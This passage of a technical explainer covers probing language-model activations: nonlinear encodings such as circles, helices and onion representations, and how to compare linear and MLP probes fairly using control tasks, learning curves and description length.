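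The real network comes close to this picture. One solver took the direction that a linear probe had learned for food, squared each activation's position along it and ranked texts by country using the result. This gave an AUC of 0.976, compared with 0.487 for a linear probe. AUC is the probability that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example, so 0.5 is chance. Another solver multiplied a position by the sign for food, which raised a linear probe's accuracy on country from 43% to 93%. A third solver's nonlinear probe reached 97.3% with only a two-dimensional view of the activations, and 94.7% with a one-dimensional view, in which a bullseye would appear as a band.

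A quadratic probe can find such an axis without a guess about food. It computes the score

hᵀAh + w·h + b

where A is a symmetric matrix that the probe learns. The eigenvectors of A are the axes along which the squared terms act, and each eigenvalue gives the strength and sign of the effect. If they all have the same sign, the boundary is a closed surface such as an ellipsoid. If one is much larger than the others, the arrangement is close to a band. In the puzzle network the largest was −8.47, more than three times the size of the next. The minus sign means that the score for country falls as an activation moves away from the centre in either direction. This axis had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the food direction, where 1 would mean that they were parallel.

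The solver who fitted the quadratic probe tested whether "country" was a combination of other labels by comparing it with the AND, OR and XOR of every pair of the other seven features. The best match was 51.2%, so the network had to represent country as a separate feature.

Splitting the texts by food would reveal the arrangement, but the relabelling procedure's transfer test could mislead. On the idealised axis, a probe trained on food texts puts its threshold at +1.5 and labels everything below it "country". All the texts without food lie below +1.5, so the probe gives them all the same label and is right on half of them. Reversing its labels gives the same accuracy. This result suggests two unrelated directions, although both groups of texts lie on one axis with the order reversed. Also comparing the weights of the probes trained on each group would show the reversal, because the weights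 point in opposite directions.

The failure also occurs at only one layer. Linear probes read country with 99% accuracy after the first layer, 43% after the second and 96% after the third. The second layer ends by setting negative values to zero. Before that, 53 of its 64 neurons were negative for nearly every text, and a linear probe on those 53 alone read country with 98.1% accuracy. Setting the negative values to zero erased this linear copy of the country information and left the bullseye arrangement.

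The later layers use the bullseye. When one solver moved activations outward from its centre, the network changed its answer from "country" to "no country" 99.2% of the time, and its other seven answers barely changed. This shows that a feature linear probes cannot read can still control an output. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because BlueDot built the network for a puzzle, and one solver suspected that it had been deliberately trained to make country hard to read.

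### Concentric magnitudes in recurrent networks

A squared or product term isn't always enough. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and keep a single activation as their memory. They trained GRUs to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30. The smallest GRUs added all the tokens together in the same space and marked each token's place in the sequence by its size:

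h ≈ s₁e(i₁) + s₂e(i₂) + s₃e(i₃) + …

Here e(i) is a vector for token i, and the scale sⱼ depends on the position j. Csordás and colleagues modelled the scale as sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b, where the exponential term gγʲ matters most. They call this an onion representation, because one has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next.

A one-dimensional example shows why a line fails. Suppose each token is +1 or −1 and each scale is 0.4 times the previous one, so that

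h = t₁ + 0.4t₂ + 0.16t₃

The last two terms add up to at most 0.56 in magnitude, so the sign of h always gives t₁. If we sort the eight possible sequences by h, the signs of t₂ run − − + + − − + + and those of t₃ alternate. The best linear probe for each token is therefore 100% accurate on t₁, 75% on t₂ and 62.5% on t₃. We can still recover all three tokens by reading t₁ from the sign of h, subtracting its term, reading t₂ from the sign of what remains, and repeating the step for t₃.

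Csordás and colleagues built a probe that peels in this way and compared it with ordinary ones:

| Numbers in the GRU's memory | Linear probe | MLP probe | Peeling probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

These scores probably count only sequences the probe got entirely right, since guessing would get a single token right about 3% of the time. The linear probe may therefore have read the first token much better than 1% suggests. Nonlinear probes can also miss information that is present. For the smallest network in the table, the MLP failed almost as badly as the linear probe, although the GRU itself repeated 97% of sequences correctly.

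Csordás and colleagues also replaced single tokens in the memory by adding sⱼ(e(new) − e(old)). In the 64-number GRU, this produced the intended sequence 87% of the time. Edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens, worked at most 1% of the time.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small GRUs use magnitudes because they have too few dimensions to give every token its own direction at every position. That would take roughly 300 directions, while the onion representation needs only 30. How the network produces its output also matters. A GRU normally receives each token it produces as its next input, which lets it subtract that token from memory. When the researchers removed this feedback, a linear probe on the 64-number GRU scored 89%.

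Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They suspect that onions could appear in transformers too, because language models also have to fit many features into limited space. But an onion only suits information that the network reads back in a fixed order, so it is an unlikely way to store something like a speaker's mood.

### Circles for days and months

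In language models, the best-known exceptions to one direction per feature are circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. If α runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, each day's position is

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Months follow the same formula with 12 in place of 7. Engels and colleagues found the circle using a linear map from the activation to these two coordinates, so a linear probe can read both. They call the feature linear in that it lies in a flat plane, but nonlinear in that it needs two dimensions.

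Whether a linear probe succeeds depends on the label. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so it can separate any unbroken run of days from the rest. "Wednesday", "the weekend" and "Monday to Thursday" are all linearly readable. "Every second day" is not. If the label is "yes" for Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday, the best line gets five of the seven days right. The months show how the difficulty grows as a label alternates more often:

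| Label | Best line on the circle | Logistic probe | Simplest probe that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 100% | 100% | linear |
| First or third quarter of the year | 75% | 50% | product of the two coordinates, after a suitable rotation |
| Every second month | 58% | 50% | sixth-degree polynomial |

The polynomial that picks out every second month is 32x⁶ − 48x⁴ + 18x² − 1, where x = cos(2πα/12). It equals +1 and −1 on alternate months. A quadratic probe that works well on a band would fail here.

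These limits apply only to the circle. The full activation also carries information about which word the model has just read. With only seven points in thousands of dimensions, a linear probe on the full activations would probably succeed on "every second day", but only by memorising seven words.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. The researchers then moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 solved only 8 weekday and 10 month problems, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have the circles without being able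 to calculate with them.

### Odd and even numbers

The most familiar alternating label is odd and even. If a network arranged the numbers 0 to 999 in order along a single line, a linear probe could hardly read it. Fu and colleagues prove that when T classes take turns along a line for K complete rounds, no linear probe can be more accurate than

1/T + (T − 1)/(KT)

With two classes and 500 rounds, that is 50.1%. Yet linear probes distinguish odd from even numbers almost perfectly in all eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues tested, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. They tested each probe on numbers left out of its training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

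Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer an explanation. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number a by a straight-line component and several periodic ones:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a spiral. When the period T is 2, the cosine is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Evenness therefore has its own direction, so a linear probe can read it, although it could not read evenness from the line or the larger circles alone. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed a number's helix from GPT-J's activations, the model's performance on addition fell about as much as when they removed the entire activation for that number.

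Remainders after division by 7 were much harder to decode. Linear probes stayed close to or below chance in seven of the eight models tested, but did well in DeepSeek-V3. Fu and colleagues report only linear probes for these pretrained models, so the seven failures could reflect either missing information or a nonlinear encoding.

### Which arrangements occur in trained language models

Lee and colleagues list published counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The table below combines their list with the cases above:

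| Arrangement | Language models trained on text | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Band or bullseye | none listed | BlueDot puzzle network |
| Sign flip | none listed | BlueDot puzzle network; disc colour in Othello-GPT |
| Concentric magnitudes | none listed | small GRUs |
| Circle | days and months in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | small networks trained on modular addition |
| Spiral | numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B; the periodic table in Llama 3 70B | none listed |

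The survey's one other entry is "centroid affinity", which it lists for the word "an" in GPT2-Large and for handwritten digits in DINOv2, an image model.

Circles and spirals, the arrangements with the best evidence in language models, leave many labels linearly readable. The arrangements that are hardest for a linear probe to read come from small or purpose-built networks. This makes nonlinear encoding a less likely explanation when a linear probe fails on a language model, but the evidence is weak because most researchers search with linear tools. As Csordás and colleagues point out, those tools can only find representations that fit the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues also restricted their survey to work that explicitly discusses this hypothesis.

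The survey suggests that nonlinear representations appear most often in a model's last layer, and it includes the number spiral among those last-layer cases. But Kantamneni and Tegmark saw the periodic structure after GPT-J's first layer and fitted the helix throughout the model, so the middle layers may contain such arrangements too.

Researchers don't always know how a model encodes information that a linear method fails to find. Earlier work had found that models learn both the relation between a country and its capital and the relation between a company and its chief executive well, but in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues found linear maps only for the first. They showed that linear maps tend to appear for pairs that occur together often in the training data. This helps predict where a linear method will fail, but it doesn't explain how the model stores the rarer pairs.

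## Training linear and nonlinear probes for a fair comparison

A performance gap between an MLP probe and a linear probe is evidence of a nonlinear encoding only if both probes are well trained. A poorly trained linear probe can produce a gap even when the concept is linearly encoded, and an overfitted MLP can hide a real gap. The linear probe is worth checking first because its failures often have ordinary causes that are easy to fix.

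### Ordinary causes of a failed linear probe

The numbers in an activation can differ enormously in size. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. The usual remedy is to subtract each number's mean over the training examples and divide by its standard deviation. A linear probe can in principle compensate for any scale by adjusting its weights, but without this step, gradient training takes much longer and may stop too early.

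Scale matters even more with a penalty on large weights, the standard protection against overfitting. The probe then minimises

loss + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the concept only shows up as a tiny change in one number, the probe needs a large weight to use it, and the penalty discourages that. A λ that is too large shrinks every weight towards zero, and one that is too small lets the probe fit noise. Since nobody knows the right value in advance, it makes sense to try several powers of ten and keep the one that works best on a validation set, a third portion of the data that serves neither for training nor for the final test.

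A shortage of examples is harder to notice, because the probe's training accuracy will look excellent. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling n points a flat boundary can reproduce. If the points have no special alignment in d dimensions, the number is

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d)]

out of 2ⁿ possible labellings. For four points in a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are XOR and its reverse.

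Now suppose a researcher has 1,400 examples and each activation has 4,096 numbers. The sum then includes every term that isn't zero, so C equals 2¹⁴⁰⁰. A linear probe can fit every possible labelling of the training examples, including XORs and coin flips, and 100% training accuracy tells the researcher nothing. The share of labellings that it can fit falls sharply at about twice the number of dimensions:

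| Examples, with 4,096 dimensions | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 100% |
| 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |

Too few examples also lower the held-out accuracy. As a simple model, suppose that the concept shifts the activation along one direction and that random noise is equally strong in all d directions. Let s be half the distance between the two class averages, divided by the noise's standard deviation. A probe that uses the difference between the two averages as its direction will have a held-out accuracy of roughly

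Φ(s² / √(s² + d/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1, the best possible linear probe is 84% accurate. With 4,096 dimensions, the expected accuracy is 56% from 100 examples, 69% from 1,400 and 80% from 10,000. Noise in real activations isn't equal in all directions, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a linearly encoded concept can look absent in a small dataset.

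The choice of layer can matter as much. In the BlueDot network, linear probes could read "country" after the first layer but not after the second. Li and Subramani found a slower decline for a word's lexeme, its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In DeBERTa-v3-Large, a linear probe's accuracy on lexemes fell from 91% at the first layer to 31% at the last. Token positions need a similar search, and a probe on activations merged from many tokens can miss what a probe on the right token would find.

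Searching over layers and positions can make a probe look accurate by chance. With 32 layers and 10 positions, there are 320 probes. If the concept is absent, each probe's accuracy on 200 balanced examples has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the best of 320 independent probes would reach about 60%. The researcher should therefore choose the layer and position on the validation set and report the accuracy on the test set.

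Wrong labels limit the score any probe can get. If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect probe scores 90%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. It helps to have two people label a sample independently and check how often they agree. When one answer is much more common than the other, AUC is a better measure than accuracy, because a probe that always gives the common answer has high accuracy but an AUC of only 0.5.

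### Choosing a nonlinear probe

There are three common choices, and each can fail in a different way. In the table, r(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is the i-th training example.

| Probe | Score for an activation h | Size with 4,096 dimensions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | hᵀAh + w·h + b | 8.4 million product terms | Reducing the dimensions first discards the concept |
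| RBF kernel | Σ αᵢ exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b | one weight per training example | A badly chosen width σ |
| MLP, 64 hidden units | v·r(Wh + c) + b | about 262,000 weights | Overfitting, or training that stalls |

A quadratic probe suits bands and sign flips, and its eigenvectors show which axis the concept lies on. But an activation with 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 distinct squares and pairwise products. Storing them for 1,400 examples would take about 47 gigabytes, and Cover's result implies that a probe with so many inputs could fit almost any labels. Researchers therefore reduce the activations first, for example to 50 dimensions, which leaves 1,275 squares and products.

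Researchers usually reduce activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. These may not include the direction that carries the concept. Li and Subramani found that in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, one or two components explained between 50% and 90% of the variance, because a few activation values were so large. Keeping 90% of the variance in those layers could discard almost all the other components. Standardising the activations before PCA helps. It also helps to train the linear probe on both the full and the reduced activations, because a drop in its score after the reduction means PCA has removed something relevant.

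An RBF (radial basis function) kernel probe compares a new activation with every training example and gives the most weight to the nearest ones. It can draw boundaries of almost any shape, but training it requires computing the similarity of every pair of training examples, which is about 2 million values for 1,400 examples and 10 billion for 100,000.

The width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the 4,096 numbers are standardised and independent, the squared distance between two random activations is about 8,192. With σ = 1, their similarity is e⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶, which is effectively zero, so the probe memorises its training examples and cannot make useful predictions about new ones. With σ = 64, the similarity is about 0.37. Even then, the squared distances typically differ by only about 2%, so a concept that affects just a few directions barely changes which examples are neighbours.

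An MLP with one hidden layer is the most common choice, and it handles many dimensions better because it learns which directions to use. It has about 64 times as many weights as the linear probe in this example, so it overfits more easily. Its training problem also isn't convex, so two runs with different random starting weights can produce different probes. The researcher should try several starting points, and tune the penalty and the number of hidden units as carefully as the linear probe's penalty.

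None of the three is sure to succeed, as the MLP's failure on small recurrent networks showed.

### A kernel probe for syntax

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, encodes grammar nonlinearly. Linguists can draw a sentence as a tree in which each word is linked to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. An earlier probe by Hewitt and Manning learned a matrix B so that the distance ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖ between two words' activations matched their distance in the tree. White and colleagues replaced this with a distance based on the RBF kernel:

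dᵢⱼ = √(2 − 2 exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²))

The matrix B has the same size as before, so the nonlinear probe has no more weights to learn than the linear one. This avoids the usual objection that a nonlinear probe wins only because it is larger. They trained the probes on multilingual BERT, using up to 12,000 sentences in each of six languages, and measured the percentage of links that each probe recovered:

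| Language | Linear | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 |

The improvement was statistically significant in every language. The RBF probe also ranked the distances between all pairs of words better than the linear probe did, but in only three of the six languages. A polynomial kernel recovered more links than the linear probe only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel never did.

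White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least some of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. They suggested that the RBF kernel works well because it resembles attention, the mechanism by which BERT combines information from different words. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the nonlinear probes and again found the RBF probe more effective than the linear one on BERT.

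But the RBF probe's formula casts doubt on the conclusion. For any given matrix B, the RBF distance between two words increases with the ordinary distance, so both put the pairs of words in the same order. The recovered tree and the ranking score depend only on that order. Using the RBF probe's B with ordinary distances would therefore give exactly the same links. The linear probe could have produced the better trees, but its training failed to find them.

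This probably happened because the RBF distance can't exceed √2, however far apart two words are in the tree. Training therefore concentrates on getting neighbouring words right, which is what the percentage of links measures. White and colleagues note that their probe focuses on nearby words. Their result is good evidence that the choice of training objective matters, but much weaker evidence of nonlinear encoding than it first appears.

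### Control tasks and selectivity

A nonlinear probe can also win by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn this way. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. No rule connects the words with their tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They defined

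selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and found large differences between probes that were almost equally accurate on the real task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP's greater capacity can thus easily explain its 0.1-point advantage on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular protection against overfitting, but it didn't consistently make the MLPs more selective. Weight penalties, smaller training sets and small hidden layers did, but only at some settings.

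The results were different when the probes had to find the word that each word depends on. An MLP with two hidden layers reached 93.9% accuracy, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, which multiplies the activations of two words. When Hewitt and Liang chose the probes' settings for selectivity, the MLP still scored higher, with 92.8% against 91.0%. They took this to suggest that a bilinear probe can't read some of ELMo's information about syntax.

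Control tasks have serious weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solver of a control task is a pure memoriser. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, but in real English it can be either.

The control therefore rewards word recognition, which a probe for grammar shouldn't need. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method, which other tests had shown to be selective, still learned a control task with 74.5% accuracy. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Activations encode the word's identity, which is all a probe needs to look up a random tag.

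A control task is most useful when it targets the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

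Low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on the concept or on something else (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). It therefore doesn't show that the concept is absent.

### Untrained networks and separate stories

An untrained network of the same design is another useful baseline. Comparing against one showed that the MLP's success on Othello-GPT depended on what the network had learned. The comparison is less clear for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained version. The untrained network preserves the identity of each word, and a probe can guess most parts of speech from that alone. Training made a larger difference to the probe's selectivity, which was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one.

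The way a researcher splits the data can create a misleading accuracy gap between linear and nonlinear probes. Suppose a dataset has 140 stories of 10 sentences each, with each story labelled by whether its main character has a false belief. If the researcher assigns the 1,400 sentences to training and test sets at random, almost every story will appear in both. A probe can then learn to associate a story's names and places with its label. An MLP is usually better at this than a linear probe, so it may score higher without using any information about belief.

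The remedy is to put all the sentences from a story in the same portion, and likewise all the sentences built from one template. A control task that gives each story a random label can check the division. If a probe beats chance on new stories, there is a leak between portions. A test set of 20% contains only 28 stories, so if a probe gets all of a story's sentences right or all of them wrong, its accuracy has a standard error of about 9 percentage points at chance.

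### Learning curves and description length

A learning curve plots held-out accuracy against the number of training examples. Hewitt and Liang, for example, trained probes on 400, about 4,000 and about 40,000 sentences. If the linear probe is still improving at the largest size, its failure may only reflect a lack of data. If it has levelled off near chance while the MLP keeps improving, a nonlinear encoding becomes more plausible.

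Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this idea into a single number. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. If they share a probe that assigns probability p(yᵢ|hᵢ) to each correct label, the sender can transmit all the labels in

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|hᵢ)

bits. The receiver also needs the probe itself, and a complicated probe takes more bits to describe. Voita and Titov's online code accounts for this without sending any weights. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, larger block, and so on until the receiver has every label.

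Two probes can reach the same accuracy on 1,000 yes-or-no labels but need different numbers of bits to encode them. Suppose one probe learns the concept from the first 100 labels, which take one bit each, and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. Each remaining label takes about 0.152 bits, so the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If the other probe needs 400 labels before it does equally well, its total is about 491 bits. The shorter code shows that the first probe found a simpler pattern.

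Voita and Titov tested an MLP on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's first layer, the MLP was 97.5% accurate on real part-of-speech tags, with an online code of 96,000 bits, and 91.9% accurate on random tags, with a code of 515,000 bits. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, it was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Selectivity was therefore negative, but the code for the real tags was still much shorter, at 173,000 bits against 302,000. They reached the same conclusions with a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights.

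To compare a linear probe with an MLP, a researcher can calculate the online code length for both. If the MLP's code is clearly shorter, its extra flexibility helped more than it hurt. The average saving over a code that ignores the activations can't exceed the mutual information between activations and labels, so a short code is good evidence that the activations contain information about the labels. A long code may only mean that the probe was unsuited to the way the information is encoded.

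### Linear and MLP probes in 25 language models

Li and Subramani's comparison shows how much the choice of measure affects the probe gap. They probed 25 models of up to about 8 billion parameters, in six languages, for lexemes and for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. Their linear probe was a ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights, and their MLP had 64 hidden units.

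They define the gap as the MLP's selectivity minus the linear probe's selectivity. This equals the difference in accuracy on the real task minus the difference on the control task. Three results for English illustrate how far apart the two kinds of gap can be, in percentage points:

| Model, layer and label | Linear accuracy | MLP accuracy | Accuracy gap | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, middle, lexeme | 61.0% | 90.1% | +29.1 | −2.1 |
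| Llama-3-8B, middle, inflection | 97.4% | 97.7% | +0.3 | −6.8 |
| GPT-2-Small, last, lexeme | 53.0% | 7.5% | −45.5 | −6.0 |

The selectivity gap was negative for most models and layers, but positive for several model families in Turkish. Li and Subramani conclude that the MLP's extra capacity mostly captures spurious correlations and that a linear probe can already read most of the available information.

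The second half of that conclusion is well supported for inflection, since linear probes were usually more than 90% accurate. But when both probes are close to 100% on the real task, the selectivity gap mainly measures how much better the MLP memorises random labels. That gap would be negative even if the MLP had used no spurious correlations on the real task.

For lexemes, the control task is too similar to the real one. It gives each word form a random label, and the word form almost entirely determines the lexeme. In Chinese, where words hardly inflect, the two tasks are nearly identical, and the linear probe's selectivity for lexemes was within 0.3 points of zero wherever Li and Subramani list it. Selectivity near zero is therefore not evidence that the models lack lexemes, and the gain of 29 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B could still reflect information that a linear probe can't decode. It could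 also reflect differences in training, because the linear probe used least squares with a fixed penalty, while the MLP used a loss designed for classification.

### Reading the probe gap

A gap between the two probes can be noise, which is worth checking before interpreting it. Both probes are tested on the same examples, so only the examples that exactly one probe gets right contribute to the gap. If the MLP alone is right on b examples and the linear probe alone on c, the gap over n examples is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. With 280 test examples, b = 40 and c = 20, the gap is 7.1 points and its standard error is 2.8. This would be fairly convincing for a single planned comparison, but not for the best of 320.

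If a positive gap remains after the controls, the activations contain information about the label that the linear probe didn't extract. If the linear probe's learning curve has also levelled off and changing the penalty, layer or label doesn't help, the likely explanations are that the network encodes the concept nonlinearly or that the MLP combined simpler features itself. The size of the gap doesn't distinguish between these explanations, as the colour probes for Othello-GPT showed.

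When linear and nonlinear probes score equally, the interpretation depends on how high the scores are. If both are high, the concept is linearly readable. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, found this for spatial relations in a Llama 3.2 model. Both kinds of probe identified relations such as "above" and "left" almost perfectly. But the prompts stated the relation outright, as in "The cup is above the table", so the probes may only have recognised the word.

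If both scores are near chance, the concept may still be encoded in a way that neither probe can read, so trying a different kind of nonlinear probe is more informative than making the MLP larger.

A negative gap suggests a problem with the MLP, because an MLP can reproduce any linear probe for a yes-or-no label with two hidden units, since r(z) − r(−z) = z. If the linear probe does well and the MLP doesn't, the MLP's training has failed. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for instance, Li and Subramani's linear probe was 91% accurate on inflection and their MLP only 67%. Lexemes are a partial exception, because 64 hidden units may be too few to separate thousands of words. But that can't be the main reason the MLP's lexeme accuracy was only 7.5% in GPT-2-Small, since the same kind of MLP reached 70.5% three quarters of the way through the model.

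When both probes are near chance but the MLP scores lower, say 49% against the linear probe's 54%, the MLP has usually overfitted. Its training accuracy will then be close to 100%, and the gap will shrink with a stronger penalty or more examples. The linear probe's 54% may reflect a weak but real signal that the MLP missed because it fitted noise, or it may be luck, in which case it should fall to chance on a new test set.

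## Did the model compute the concept, or did the probe?

When a well-trained MLP probe detects a concept that a linear probe misses, either the model computed the concept and stored it nonlinearly, or the MLP probe computed it from simpler features. Researchers disagree about how much computation a probe should be allowed to do, mostly because they want probes to measure different things.

### Probes as estimates of information

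Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They start from the premise that probing estimates the mutual information between a label T and the activations R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the activation, in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly for a real network. But a probe's average loss in bits, written H_q(T|R), can't be lower than H(T|R), so

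I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

For a balanced yes-or-no label, H(T) is 1 bit. If a linear probe's loss is also 1 bit, the activations carry at least 0 bits about the label, which is true of any activations. If an MLP's loss is 0.2 bits, they carry at least 0.8 bits. A probe with lower loss always gives a better bound, so on this view it makes no sense to restrict the probe. It also makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the concept or the probe merely learned the task, because the probe can only learn the task if the activations carry the information.

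The same theory also makes strong probes much less interesting. If every sentence produces different activations in BERT, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations carry exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for any network that produces different activations for different sentences, however little the network had learned. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that we can learn only about language from a perfect probe.

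Their own measurements show how far real probes are from that ideal. They trained 50 MLPs for each estimate, kept the best, and compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, BERT reduced the uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText reduced it to 0.39. But fastText did better in six of the eleven languages, including Turkish, where it left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.36.

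BERT's activations can't contain less information than fastText's vectors, because one could identify the word from the activation and look up its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the apparent shortfall to the difficulty of learning such functions from limited data. So even their carefully tuned MLPs partly measured how easy the information was to extract. The researchers recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly.

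### The case for weak probes

Researchers who prefer weak probes want to know what the rest of the network can do with an activation. Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with d₂ neurons consists of only d₂ linear probes. That layer cannot immediately use a concept that takes a long calculation to extract.

A strong probe may also compute something that the network hasn't computed yet. Suppose a network is given "17 × 6" and has to output whether the product is more than 100. After the first layer, its activations may encode just the two numbers, but a large enough MLP probe could learn to multiply them and answer correctly. The probe's success would show only that the activations encode the numbers and that an MLP can multiply them.

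This argument is a reason to distrust a strong probe's success, but it doesn't show that networks can use only what a linear probe can read. Neurons apply a nonlinear function to their weighted sums, and the next set of weights combines the results. In a transformer, this happens in each block's MLP, which has the same basic design as an MLP probe and is usually much wider. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that linear readability makes a feature easier to study and edit, but doesn't rule out networks also encoding and using information nonlinearly. The later layers of the BlueDot network, for example, encoded and used "country" this way.

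### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a middle position by defining information relative to what a reader can compute. One first chooses a family V of probes, such as all linear ones. Then

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any probe f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where f[x](y) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label y after seeing x, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average for probes that see nothing. If V contains every possible function, I_V is the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, I_V measures what a linear probe can read.

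XOR shows the difference between linearly usable information and mutual information. A logistic probe does no better than chance on a balanced XOR of two features, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If the next layer also writes the product of the two features along a separate direction, the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

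Computation can thus create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting an intercepted message. The encrypted text already contains the enemy's plans, but nobody can act on them until someone decrypts it.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use the same theory to answer the argument for using the strongest probe. They point out that a function assigning each sentence a unique number has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do. They conclude that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing.

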